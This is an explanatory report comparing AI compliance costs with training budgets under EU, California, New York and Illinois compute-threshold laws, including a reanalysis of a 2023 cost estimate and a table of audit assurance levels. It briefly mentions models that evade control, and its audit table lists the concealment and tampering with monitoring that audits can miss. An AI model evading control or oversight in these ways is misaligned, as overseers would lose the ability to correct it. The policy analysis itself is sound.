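# Compliance costs under AI training-compute thresholds compared with training budgets

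## Compute thresholds and the duties they trigger

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places duties on the developer of an AI model. The European Union uses such thresholds in its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois each set one in a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day. The duties all add to the developer's costs, and they range from publishing a document to testing a model for dangerous abilities and guarding it against theft.

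A company that trains a language model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the higher of the two European thresholds, and offers it to customers in Europe must notify the European Commission, possibly before training ends. It must also document and evaluate the model, have testers attack it, address the risks they find and report serious incidents. If its next model passes 10^26 operations and its revenue is high enough, Illinois law will also require it to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. How these compliance costs compare with the cost of training, which involves running thousands of specialised chips for weeks, matters to legislators because a cheap duty is easier to make binding than an expensive one. An estimate from 2023 quantifies the comparison, but it covers Article 28b, a draft provision of the AI Act, and not the rules that developers now face.

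### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps a developer uses to train a model. Chipmakers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which measures speed.

A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model. For the usual kind of language model, training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

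training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods for estimating training compute. The first uses the number of parameters and the amount of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold of 10^25. The second uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, working at 40 percent of that peak for 30 days, perform about 10^25 operations.

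The measure appeals to lawmakers in large part because developers settle these quantities before a run begins, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider how well a developer can tell before training whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

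Training runs that use more compute also cost more. The 30-day run above takes 7.2 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP on the same equipment would take about ten times as many. A high threshold therefore excludes most companies with small budgets, and the California legislature listed "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as one of its aims.

However, operations, money and ability are only loosely linked. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and better chips make each operation cheaper. Chapter V of the AI Act, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, provides for the Commission to amend the thresholds for both reasons. The three state laws count operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, so a developer can cross the threshold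 by improving an existing model.

### The laws in December 2026

The European and Californian thresholds are in force. New York and Illinois have enacted theirs, but neither law takes effect until 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | None | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
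| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | All of the above, plus notification, model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same dates |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
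| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same | Much as in New York, plus an annual independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |

Both European thresholds allow exceptions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that exceeds 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, though a narrow model above that threshold may not count and a versatile one below it may. Above 10^25 FLOP, the act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm to a whole society or market. The provider, the company that places the model on the European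 market, can contest that classification but must still notify the Commission. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this notice may be due during training. A company that modifies someone else's model with enough compute can also become a provider, but its duties cover only the modification.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers began on schedule. The EU's 2026 delay to its AI rules applies to high-risk AI systems, whose rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until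 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed itself to changing the 10^25 threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

The three American laws share most of their text. All three address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

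Each law also has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", and one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". In California, smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. Only large frontier developers must write a framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on the risks of using their own models internally. Start-ups that spend heavily on training but earn little therefore avoid most of the compliance costs, which would burden them more than other companies if the costs were fixed.

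New York's version is a little stricter in places. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in the framework (New York State Senate, 2026), while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities.

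Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must retain an independent third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. Because so much of the three laws' wording matches, a developer can probably use most of one framework in all three states, in which case each further law adds less to compliance costs than the first did. Congress could still displace all three laws. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

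### Earlier American thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy. It required companies training models above that threshold to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 1047 (2024) set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also required that the computation cost more than $100 million. Beyond reporting, developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down promptly, carry out safety testing and submit to annual third-party audits (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened an expert group, whose report led to SB 53. California Legislature staff described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

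New York's RAISE Act originally applied above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 introduced California's revenue test. None of the three state laws now refers to what a model cost to train. They classify developers by revenue, which is a weak indicator of the size of any one training budget.

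### Paperwork, testing and changes to the model

The duties in these laws are of three kinds, and the cost of each depends on different things.

Paperwork includes frameworks, reports on new models, technical documentation, notifications, incident reports and disclosure statements. The European Commission's submission list for general-purpose models includes a safety and security framework and a model report. Developers pay for this mostly in staff and lawyers' time. Paperwork is close to a fixed cost, because a model with ten times the training compute does not need a report ten times as long. The number of releases matters more, since SB 53 requires a report with every new frontier model and every substantially modified version. Developers would do some of the work without any law. Large developers already publish system cards, which describe a model and its tests at release, and California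 accepts a system card in place of a separate report if it contains the required information.

Two administrative costs are easy to overlook. One is the expense of running the New York and Illinois laws, which each state divides among the large frontier developers, so each company's share depends on the size of the regulator's office and the number of companies paying for it. The other is answering regulators' questions. The EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.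 Companies can hardly budget for such requests, because their number depends on events.

Testing is a direct duty only in Europe, where providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and deliberately try to make them misbehave (adversarial testing). The cost depends on how many dangers the developer examines, how many versions of the model it tests and how hard the testers try. The same test also costs more to run on a larger model.

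The state laws prescribe no particular test. A large developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it approaches the use of outside evaluators, and must then do what its framework promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents this as a deliberate choice to have companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check the claims. This complicates cost estimates, because a developer that promises little testing pays less to comply than a more careful competitor under the same statute. Europe also leaves a good deal to providers, according to an open letter that Uuk summarises. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about their compute and test results.

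Under the Illinois act, an auditor examines the developer's unredacted documents and internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The act doesn't require the auditor to test the model, so the audit should cost less than a full technical evaluation. However, the auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, which few firms can offer yet. California may add a similar requirement. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and shutdown mechanisms.

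Changes to the model or its security are the hardest to price because they depend on the test results. A developer may have little to change if it finds nothing alarming, but if it finds that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, it may have to add filters, retrain the model, restrict who can use it or postpone the release. The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model and its infrastructure adequately, but it specifies no sum or technical standard that would cap the cost. In the American states, these duties are again set out in the developer's own framework, which must cover mitigation and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Only part of the cost of security is attributable to the law, because the same locks and access controls protect all of a company's models and its trade secrets.

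## The 2023 estimate of cost shares from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimates cost shares, meaning compliance cost divided by the training budget, for models of different sizes. The estimate covers paperwork and testing but not changes to the model. The cost share was 1.34 percent for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 0.07 percent for one trained with 10^26. The policy institute released the memo in December 2023, as the EU's institutions approached their last round of negotiations on the AI Act. The institute called these costs negligible and urged the negotiators to adopt stricter rules than the ones they were discussing.

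The short memo states most of its assumptions, so readers can recalculate nearly every figure. Doing so shows that the result at 10^26 FLOP is robust to changes in the assumptions, while the result at 10^24 FLOP depends heavily on one guess about staff costs.

### Draft Article 28b

Article 28b was the European Parliament's proposal for foundation models, which the final act calls general-purpose AI models. Parliament adopted it on 14 June 2023 as part of its negotiating position. Under the text in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), every provider had to do seven things before releasing a model:

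- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people, their rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts, and document the risks that remained
- train only on data under suitable governance, with checks for bias
- design the model to be predictable, interpretable, correctable, safe and secure, and test it for these qualities
- limit energy use and waste, and make consumption measurable
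- write technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model
- set up a quality management system, a set of written procedures for ensuring and recording compliance
- register the model in an EU database

Providers also had to keep the documentation available for ten years. Those whose models generated text, images, audio or video had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

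The article had no compute threshold, so it applied to models of every size, including free and open-source releases and commercial services. Microsoft (2023) told the negotiators in September that several of these requirements were inappropriate for model providers or "risk being disproportionate in practice". Its first example was the duty to mitigate risks, because most risks depend on how others later use the model. Microsoft was objecting to an open-ended responsibility, and the cost of writing documents does not address that objection.

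By the end of November, the member states' governments were considering much lighter rules. The presidency of the Council, which represents them, circulated a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and described it as containing "only very limited obligations". All providers would evaluate and document their models, and those whose models posed systemic risk would have extra duties. The text presumed high-impact capabilities only above 10^26 FLOP, which no model had then reached. It also counted a model as having wide market reach once 10,000 business users in the EU had access to it. Providers could show compliance by following a code of practice.

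The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b because it was the most demanding text still under negotiation, and the institute therefore considered the estimate an upper bound. Legislators never enacted that text. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) found that Parliament's draft, which contained Article 28b, treated all providers equally, whereas the final act has two tiers. They counted 25 requirements in the final act, most of them disclosures to authorities or to companies that build on the model. The final rules for the largest models still include the main components of Article 28b (evaluation, documentation and risk mitigation).

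### The compliance bill

The institute aimed to measure incremental compliance cost, the spending that a developer would not have incurred without the law. It counted three items: internal evaluation, external evaluation, and documentation together with quality management.

For internal evaluation, the institute assumed that the provider adds five full-time people to its existing testing team for three months. Three are operations or legal officers, each paid €200,000 a year, and two are research scientists or professional red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, each paid €424,906 a year. The higher salary comes from an Anthropic advertisement for the best-paid job of its kind that the institute found. Three months' pay is €150,000 for the officers and about €212,500 for the researchers, a total of about €362,500.

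That figure is for 10^24 FLOP. The institute assumed the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute, because more capable models tend to be harder to predict and control. Internal evaluation takes four months at 10^25 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, it takes 5.33 months and costs €644,042.

The cost of external evaluation, meaning testing by an outside body, has three parts. Outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, for about €27,600 a month. The provider assigns the equivalent of one and a half staff to help them, at about €34,400 a month. The evaluating body also charges a flat €30,000 for support costs. The institute based the flat fee on conformity checks in other industries, which cost from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. A one-month evaluation therefore costs about €92,000.

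Some models fail the evaluation and need a second one, which the institute assumed they always pass. So the expected cost is:

external evaluation = cost of one attempt × (1 + chance of failing the first)

The institute assumed a chance of failure of 10 percent at 10^24 FLOP, 50 percent at 10^25, 75 percent for GPT-4 and 90 percent at 10^26. At 10^24, the expected cost is €91,965 × 1.1, or €101,162. At 10^26, the institute also assumed a stricter, three-month evaluation, which raises the cost of one attempt to about €216,000 and the expected cost to €410,201.

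These were forecasts rather than market prices. In 2023, academics and non-profit groups such as METR carried out most outside evaluations. The institute expected evaluations in a mature market to be closer to routine product audits, an assumption that can be checked against later audit prices.

Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 at every model size, with €330,000 for the quality management system and €30,000 for the documents. The €330,000 comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an outside study ordered by the European Commission, though the institute credited the numbers to the Commission's own 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act. The difference matters a little because, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they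 had left quality management out of their own assessment since most companies making AI systems already have it.

Renda and colleagues got the figure largely from one health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. They then presented his numbers at a workshop, where six of eleven respondents thought them the most realistic. The total for a company with no existing system was €193,000 to €330,050, at a labour cost of €32 an hour. Around €105,000 of the upper figure is for outside auditors and reviewers.

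The Future Society's memo counts product documentation twice, because the €330,050 already includes up to €30,000 for it. The memo also assumes the most expensive case. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the think tank that led the study, responded to a critic's reading of its figures by stressing that a company pays the full amount only if it has no quality management system. Upgrading an existing system and certifying a product costs €117,750 to €174,800.

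However, the memo omits the €71,400 a year that Renda and colleagues estimated for maintaining the system, nearly all of which is the salary of one employee at €32 an hour. At the €200,000 salary that the institute used elsewhere, that employee and the annual audit would cost about €209,000 a year. One year of this would raise the total compliance cost at 10^24 FLOP by a quarter.

### The training budget

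The institute based the training budgets in the ratio on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It assumed that training GPT-4 took 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and estimated that OpenAI needed 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million in total.

The chip count is weakly sourced. It is the midpoint of a range of 20,000 to 30,000 that the institute took from a Tom's Hardware article reporting an estimate by the market research firm TrendForce (2023). TrendForce estimated that processing the training data for OpenAI's GPT model in 2020 required around 20,000 chips, and projected that running ChatGPT commercially would require more than 30,000, so neither number was an estimate for training GPT-4.

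As a second method, the institute took OpenAI's 2022 spending on computing and data, rounded to $400 million, and assumed that 70 percent of it went on chips. That gives about €259 million, which is close to the first method's result. But Futurism, repeating a breakdown published by Fortune, described the unrounded figure of $416 million as the company's whole bill for computing and data that year. That bill would have covered running existing products and work on other models as well as GPT-4.

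Chips are 70 percent of the hardware cost in the institute's model, and the remaining 30 percent, mostly networking equipment, adds €124 million. (A footnote in the memo gives €111 million, which is the 30 percent share under the lower chip estimate. The difference changes the budget by less than 3 percent.) Energy adds €1.9 million. For labour, the institute assumed that half of OpenAI's staff worked on GPT-4 and halved the $89.31 million that the company reportedly spent on staff in 2022, which gives €41.4 million.

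To get from GPT-4 to other sizes, the institute scaled hardware and energy in proportion to training compute and held labour constant. A model of 10^24 FLOP needs a little under 1,200 chips on this reckoning, and one of 10^26 FLOP well over 100,000. The budget in millions of euros is roughly:

training budget ≈ 41.4 + 193 × (training compute ÷ 10^25 FLOP)

| Training compute | Chips (€m) | Other hardware (€m) | Labour (€m) | Energy (€m) | Total (€m) |
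|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 13.5 | 5.8 | 41.4 | 0.1 | 60.7 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 134.6 | 57.7 | 41.4 | 0.9 | 234.5 |
| GPT-4 (2.15 × 10^25) | 289.3 | 124.0 | 41.4 | 1.9 | 456.5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,359.7 | 582.7 | 41.4 | 8.7 | 1,992.5 |

The last row is about 1 percent higher than the formula gives, apparently because the institute rounded the ratio of 10^26 FLOP to GPT-4's compute up to 4.7.

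These estimates use a purchase basis, which charges the full price of the hardware to one model even though the chips can later train and run others. The Future Society justified this by arguing that capital was the bottleneck, because cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent for such a run and developers had to buy their own chips. It also regarded compliance as an investment that earns a company reputation and access to business customers, so it thought it fair to compare compliance with the investment in hardware. It ignored any value the hardware and the compliance work would retain afterwards.

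The choice makes the institute's estimate of the training budget large, at €234 million. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model at 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions of euros. With a smaller budget, the same compliance cost would be a larger share.

### The resulting cost shares

| Training compute | Internal evaluation (€) | External evaluation (€) | Documents and quality management (€) | Total bill (€) | Cost share |
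|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 362,500 | 101,162 | 360,000 | 823,662 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 483,333 | 137,948 | 360,000 | 981,281 | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 | 507,500 | 160,939 | 360,000 | 1,028,439 | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 644,042 | 410,201 | 360,000 | 1,414,243 | 0.07% |

The memo prints the percentages but not the total bills, which follow from its stated costs and durations. At 10^24 FLOP the three items come to €823,662. Dividing by the budget of €60,683,754 gives 1.36 percent, not the published 1.34. The published figure appears only if the compliance bill goes into the denominator too:

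823,662 ÷ (60,683,754 + 823,662) = 1.34 percent

The institute's "total investment" is the training budget plus the cost of compliance. Including compliance costs in the total makes little difference at these sizes, but it would matter if compliance were expensive, because a share calculated this way can never reach 100 percent.

Between the top and bottom rows, training compute rises a hundredfold and the budget about 33-fold, while the compliance bill rises by 72 percent. Nearly all of the fall in the cost share comes from the budget growing faster than the compliance bill. This difference in growth follows from the assumptions that documents cost the same for every model and that testing takes only a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute. The institute had no observed compliance bills to check either assumption against.

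The Future Society wanted models of 10^24 FLOP to face stricter binding duties than those Parliament, Council and Commission were then negotiating, and had "great confidence" that such rules would not hinder innovation. By its count, only six private companies had built models above 10^24 FLOP: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together they had built ten, two of them above 10^25. Even if the estimated cost share is right, whether a small share justifies a binding rule is a separate question.

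The institute expressed less confidence in its method than in its conclusion, calling the estimate preliminary and the calculations "back-of-the-envelope". It noted that no technical standards existed for Article 28b and that data were scarce in a fast-changing field. It described the memo as a working document that it would keep updating.

### How conservative the estimate is

The Future Society repeatedly described its assumptions as conservative, meaning that they should overstate the cost share, and some of them do. It based evaluators' pay on the highest advertised salary it could find, which is generous for a typical evaluator. It included the cost of building a quality management system from nothing, though few of the six companies are likely to have needed to do so. Adding the cost of five new staff to that of an existing testing team also looks cautious for a company that already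 tests its models heavily.

The institute used San Francisco salaries, which it noted are usually two or three times higher than European ones. But five of the six companies on its list are American and would presumably do much of this work in the United States, so these salaries are closer to a realistic price than to a safety margin. The estimate also excludes employer taxes, benefits, and the computing time for running the tests.

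The estimate assumes that nine out of ten models at 10^26 FLOP fail their first evaluation, but the only cost it adds for a failure is the price of a second evaluation. It includes nothing for diagnosing and repairing the model, or for the delay. The institute reasoned that a provider whose model failed twice would have invested too little in compliance for its costs to be representative. That is a reason to ignore second failures, but not to omit the costs of repair and delay after a first one.

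The estimate also omits the costs of data governance, measuring energy use, safeguards against illegal output and the copyright summary. Some omitted costs are small, such as the fee for registering an AI product, which Renda and colleagues put at about €200. Others could be large. Checking the sources and biases of trillions of words of training data is a different kind of task from writing a report, and its cost probably grows with the dataset.

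The same 2021 study from which The Future Society drew its quality management figure found much higher cost shares once it included the work itself. Besides quality management, Renda and colleagues costed five substantive requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight and accuracy, at roughly 17 percent of the investment in the system. CEPS explained that this figure applies in full only to a company that does none of the work already. It also concerns products that usually cost far less to build than a model of 10^24 FLOP, so it can't simply replace the 1.34 percent.

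The institute replies that developers do this work anyway. For instance, they already train their models to avoid harmful speech because customers want it and existing laws require it, and they use efficient hardware because it saves them money. Excluding such spending from an incremental estimate is correct, provided that the developer would have done the work to the required standard without the new law.

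The day after Parliament's vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, which scored ten providers on 12 of the 22 requirements they identified in the draft. Each requirement was worth up to four points. Three providers, including Anthropic, scored less than a quarter of the maximum of 48, and only one, the open-source project of Hugging Face and BigScience, reached three quarters. Scores were especially low on copyright, energy, risk mitigation and evaluation. None of the ten providers explained why they could not mitigate the remaining risks, although the draft required them to.

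This weakens the assumption that existing practice covered most of the article but doesn't refute it, because the researchers could score only what the companies had made public. A company may test a model thoroughly without publishing the results. OpenAI, for example, deliberately withheld details of the training data and compute from its report on GPT-4. The Stanford group leaned towards The Future Society's view on cost, and thought that in many cases the extra work would be minimal compared with building the model. A provider that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on each requirement would have scored 42 out of 48. However, the group had left out some of the most substantive requirements because outsiders could not assess them, and warned that its scores understated the difficulty of full compliance.

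The omissions matter much more at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, compliance costs would have to be about 70 times larger than the institute estimated to reach 5 percent of the training budget. At 10^24 FLOP, a less than fourfold increase would be enough, and hiring a few more specialists for a year and repairing one failed model could account for it.

### The labour figure

The result at 10^24 FLOP has a further weakness in its budget. The institute attributed €60.7 million to a model at that scale, of which €41.4 million, or 68 percent, is labour and only €19.3 million is hardware and energy.

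The labour figure is reasonable for GPT-4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a detailed 2024 cost study, also found that staff cost tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4. Counting only half of OpenAI's staff was also cautious, since a smaller training budget raises the compliance cost share. It is less reasonable to assign the same €41.4 million to a model with less than a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, as the institute does. The developer of that smaller model would then need half of OpenAI's 2022 workforce for a year to use fewer than 1,200 chips.

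This is defensible up to a point. A new model takes research and engineering whatever the size of the final run, and the companies training at 10^24 FLOP in 2023 were mostly large firms or well-funded start-ups with big teams. But a small company that follows published methods could manage with far fewer people. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, which Article 28b would also have covered, the formula gives a budget of €43 million, about 96 percent of it for staff.

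Lowering the labour figure has a large effect at 10^24. With the compliance bill kept out of the denominator, the cost share starts at 1.36 percent. Halving labour raises it to 2.1 percent, and a team costing €10 million raises it to 2.8 percent. If labour drops out altogether, so that the comparison is with hardware and energy alone, the share is about 4.3 percent, more than three times the published figure. (Under the institute's own method, with compliance in the denominator, it is 4.1 percent.)

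The same change has little effect for larger models. Excluding labour raises the share from 0.42 to 0.51 percent at 10^25 FLOP and leaves it at 0.07 percent at 10^26. At that size, the share depends mainly on the price of hardware. Halving that price would double the share at 10^26, to 0.14 percent, but would raise it only from 1.4 to 1.6 percent at 10^24.

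## What compliance costs in hours, audits and evaluations

In 2023, The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model. Others have since estimated the cost of reporting to a government, keeping a safety protocol and paying for an audit. These estimates come from an American agency, a think-tank analyst who asked language models, and a group of researchers who want audits to become routine. None is based on actual compliance costs, but together they give a rough check on the 2023 figure.

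### Reporting to the US government

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule to implement the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report. BIS would then send more detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The rule did not require companies to run any tests, so its cost is almost entirely paperwork.

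BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It did not explain how it reached the total or convert it into dollars. Divided among 15 companies, the total is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. That is the lowest average consistent with BIS's estimates, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for American businesses, called it the maximum for one company. If only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, the average would be 1,000.

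The Chamber told BIS that its members thought the estimate too low, because a report would need input from lawyers and from the staff who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand. The Chamber asked for annual instead of quarterly reports but offered no estimate of its own. Its members know what the work involves, but they also had an interest in a high figure.

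*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that two technology trade groups made the same objection. It also cites a critic's estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. The critic is the chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, and is unlikely to be an expert on training frontier models. At $150 an hour, the upper figure would pay for more than 5,400 hours of reporting by a single company, which is more than BIS expected for the whole industry.

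Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. In *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 of the largest information requests at four agencies, not including Commerce. Where the agencies had no data, they relied on their staff's judgement. In 76 cases they put no dollar value on the public's time. One agency understated the burden of a request by as much as $270 million and another overstated one by more than 12 million hours, and reviewers missed both errors. Agencies recorded consulting the public beyond the standard notice in 113 cases, but only six of those consultations dealt with the hours. Since the errors ran in both directions, GAO's findings are a reason to distrust the BIS figure but not to assume it is too low.

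The dispute matters little at 10^26 FLOP. A company would have to spend about 143,000 hours a year on reporting, the work of 69 full-time employees, for the cost to reach 1 percent of the training budget The Future Society estimates for a run of that size. The official average is 430 times smaller. Nobody measured the actual hours, because President Trump revoked the executive order before BIS had issued a final rule.

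### Safety protocols

New York's RAISE Act, as first drafted, would have required developers to follow testing procedures and a written safety protocol, review the protocol every year, keep test records for five years and undergo regular outside audits. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) gave the bill to several leading language models and asked how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

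A reasonable rate for converting these hours into money is $150 an hour. The five-person evaluation team in The Future Society's estimate would cost almost exactly that per person on average, before taxes and benefits. Rinehart found a similar rate, $148 an hour, for cybersecurity consultants on a website that collects contractors' rates. Economists working for California used a much lower rate of $56.40 an hour for a privacy rule because they included clerical staff.

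| Duty | Source of the estimate | Hours per company per year | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports to BIS | BIS, assuming 15 companies | 333 | $50,000 |
| Quarterly reports to BIS | Language models | 280 to 1,140 | $42,000 to $171,000 |
| Draft RAISE Act, first year | Language models | 1,070 to 2,810 | $160,500 to $421,500 |
| Draft RAISE Act, later years | Language models | 280 to 1,600 | $42,000 to $240,000 |

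The highest figure, about $420,000, is 0.02 percent of the training budget The Future Society estimated for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the final act applies. It is also close to what the institute allowed for internal evaluation at 10^24 FLOP, assuming five people working for three months, or about 2,600 hours.

The agreement is weak support for either number. In the earlier article, Rinehart described prompting ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. The idea came partly from a study in which Park and colleagues used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. Park and colleagues based the simulations on interviews with those people and then compared the simulations with them. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers had no real counterparts, and the models had no time sheets to draw on. Rinehart could compare their answers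 only with official forecasts, which nobody had verified either.

Estimates also varied by model. For the BIS rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, partly because each divided the work into different tasks. Rinehart concluded that official projections may be too optimistic, although ChatGPT's estimate for this rule was below the official one and Grok's only slightly above it. The second article treats the spread of RAISE Act estimates as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable. A simpler explanation is that the models had little information to work from, since their estimates differed fourfold even for the BIS rule, which required only reports. To Rinehart's credit, the first article calls all of these estimates "heroic".

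The draft was also stricter than the law New York finally passed, which doesn't require audits, so the count of hours should be too high for the final law. It would understate the cost of a law that does require audits, because it leaves out the auditor's fee.

### What an audit costs

The most detailed public prices for audits come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular independent audits of leading AI companies. Some of its authors work at organisations that already test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well and also want more of it done. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims.

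| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
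| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, internal safety documents, staff in several departments | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of test results, policies that staff do not follow | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models including their weights, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
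| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

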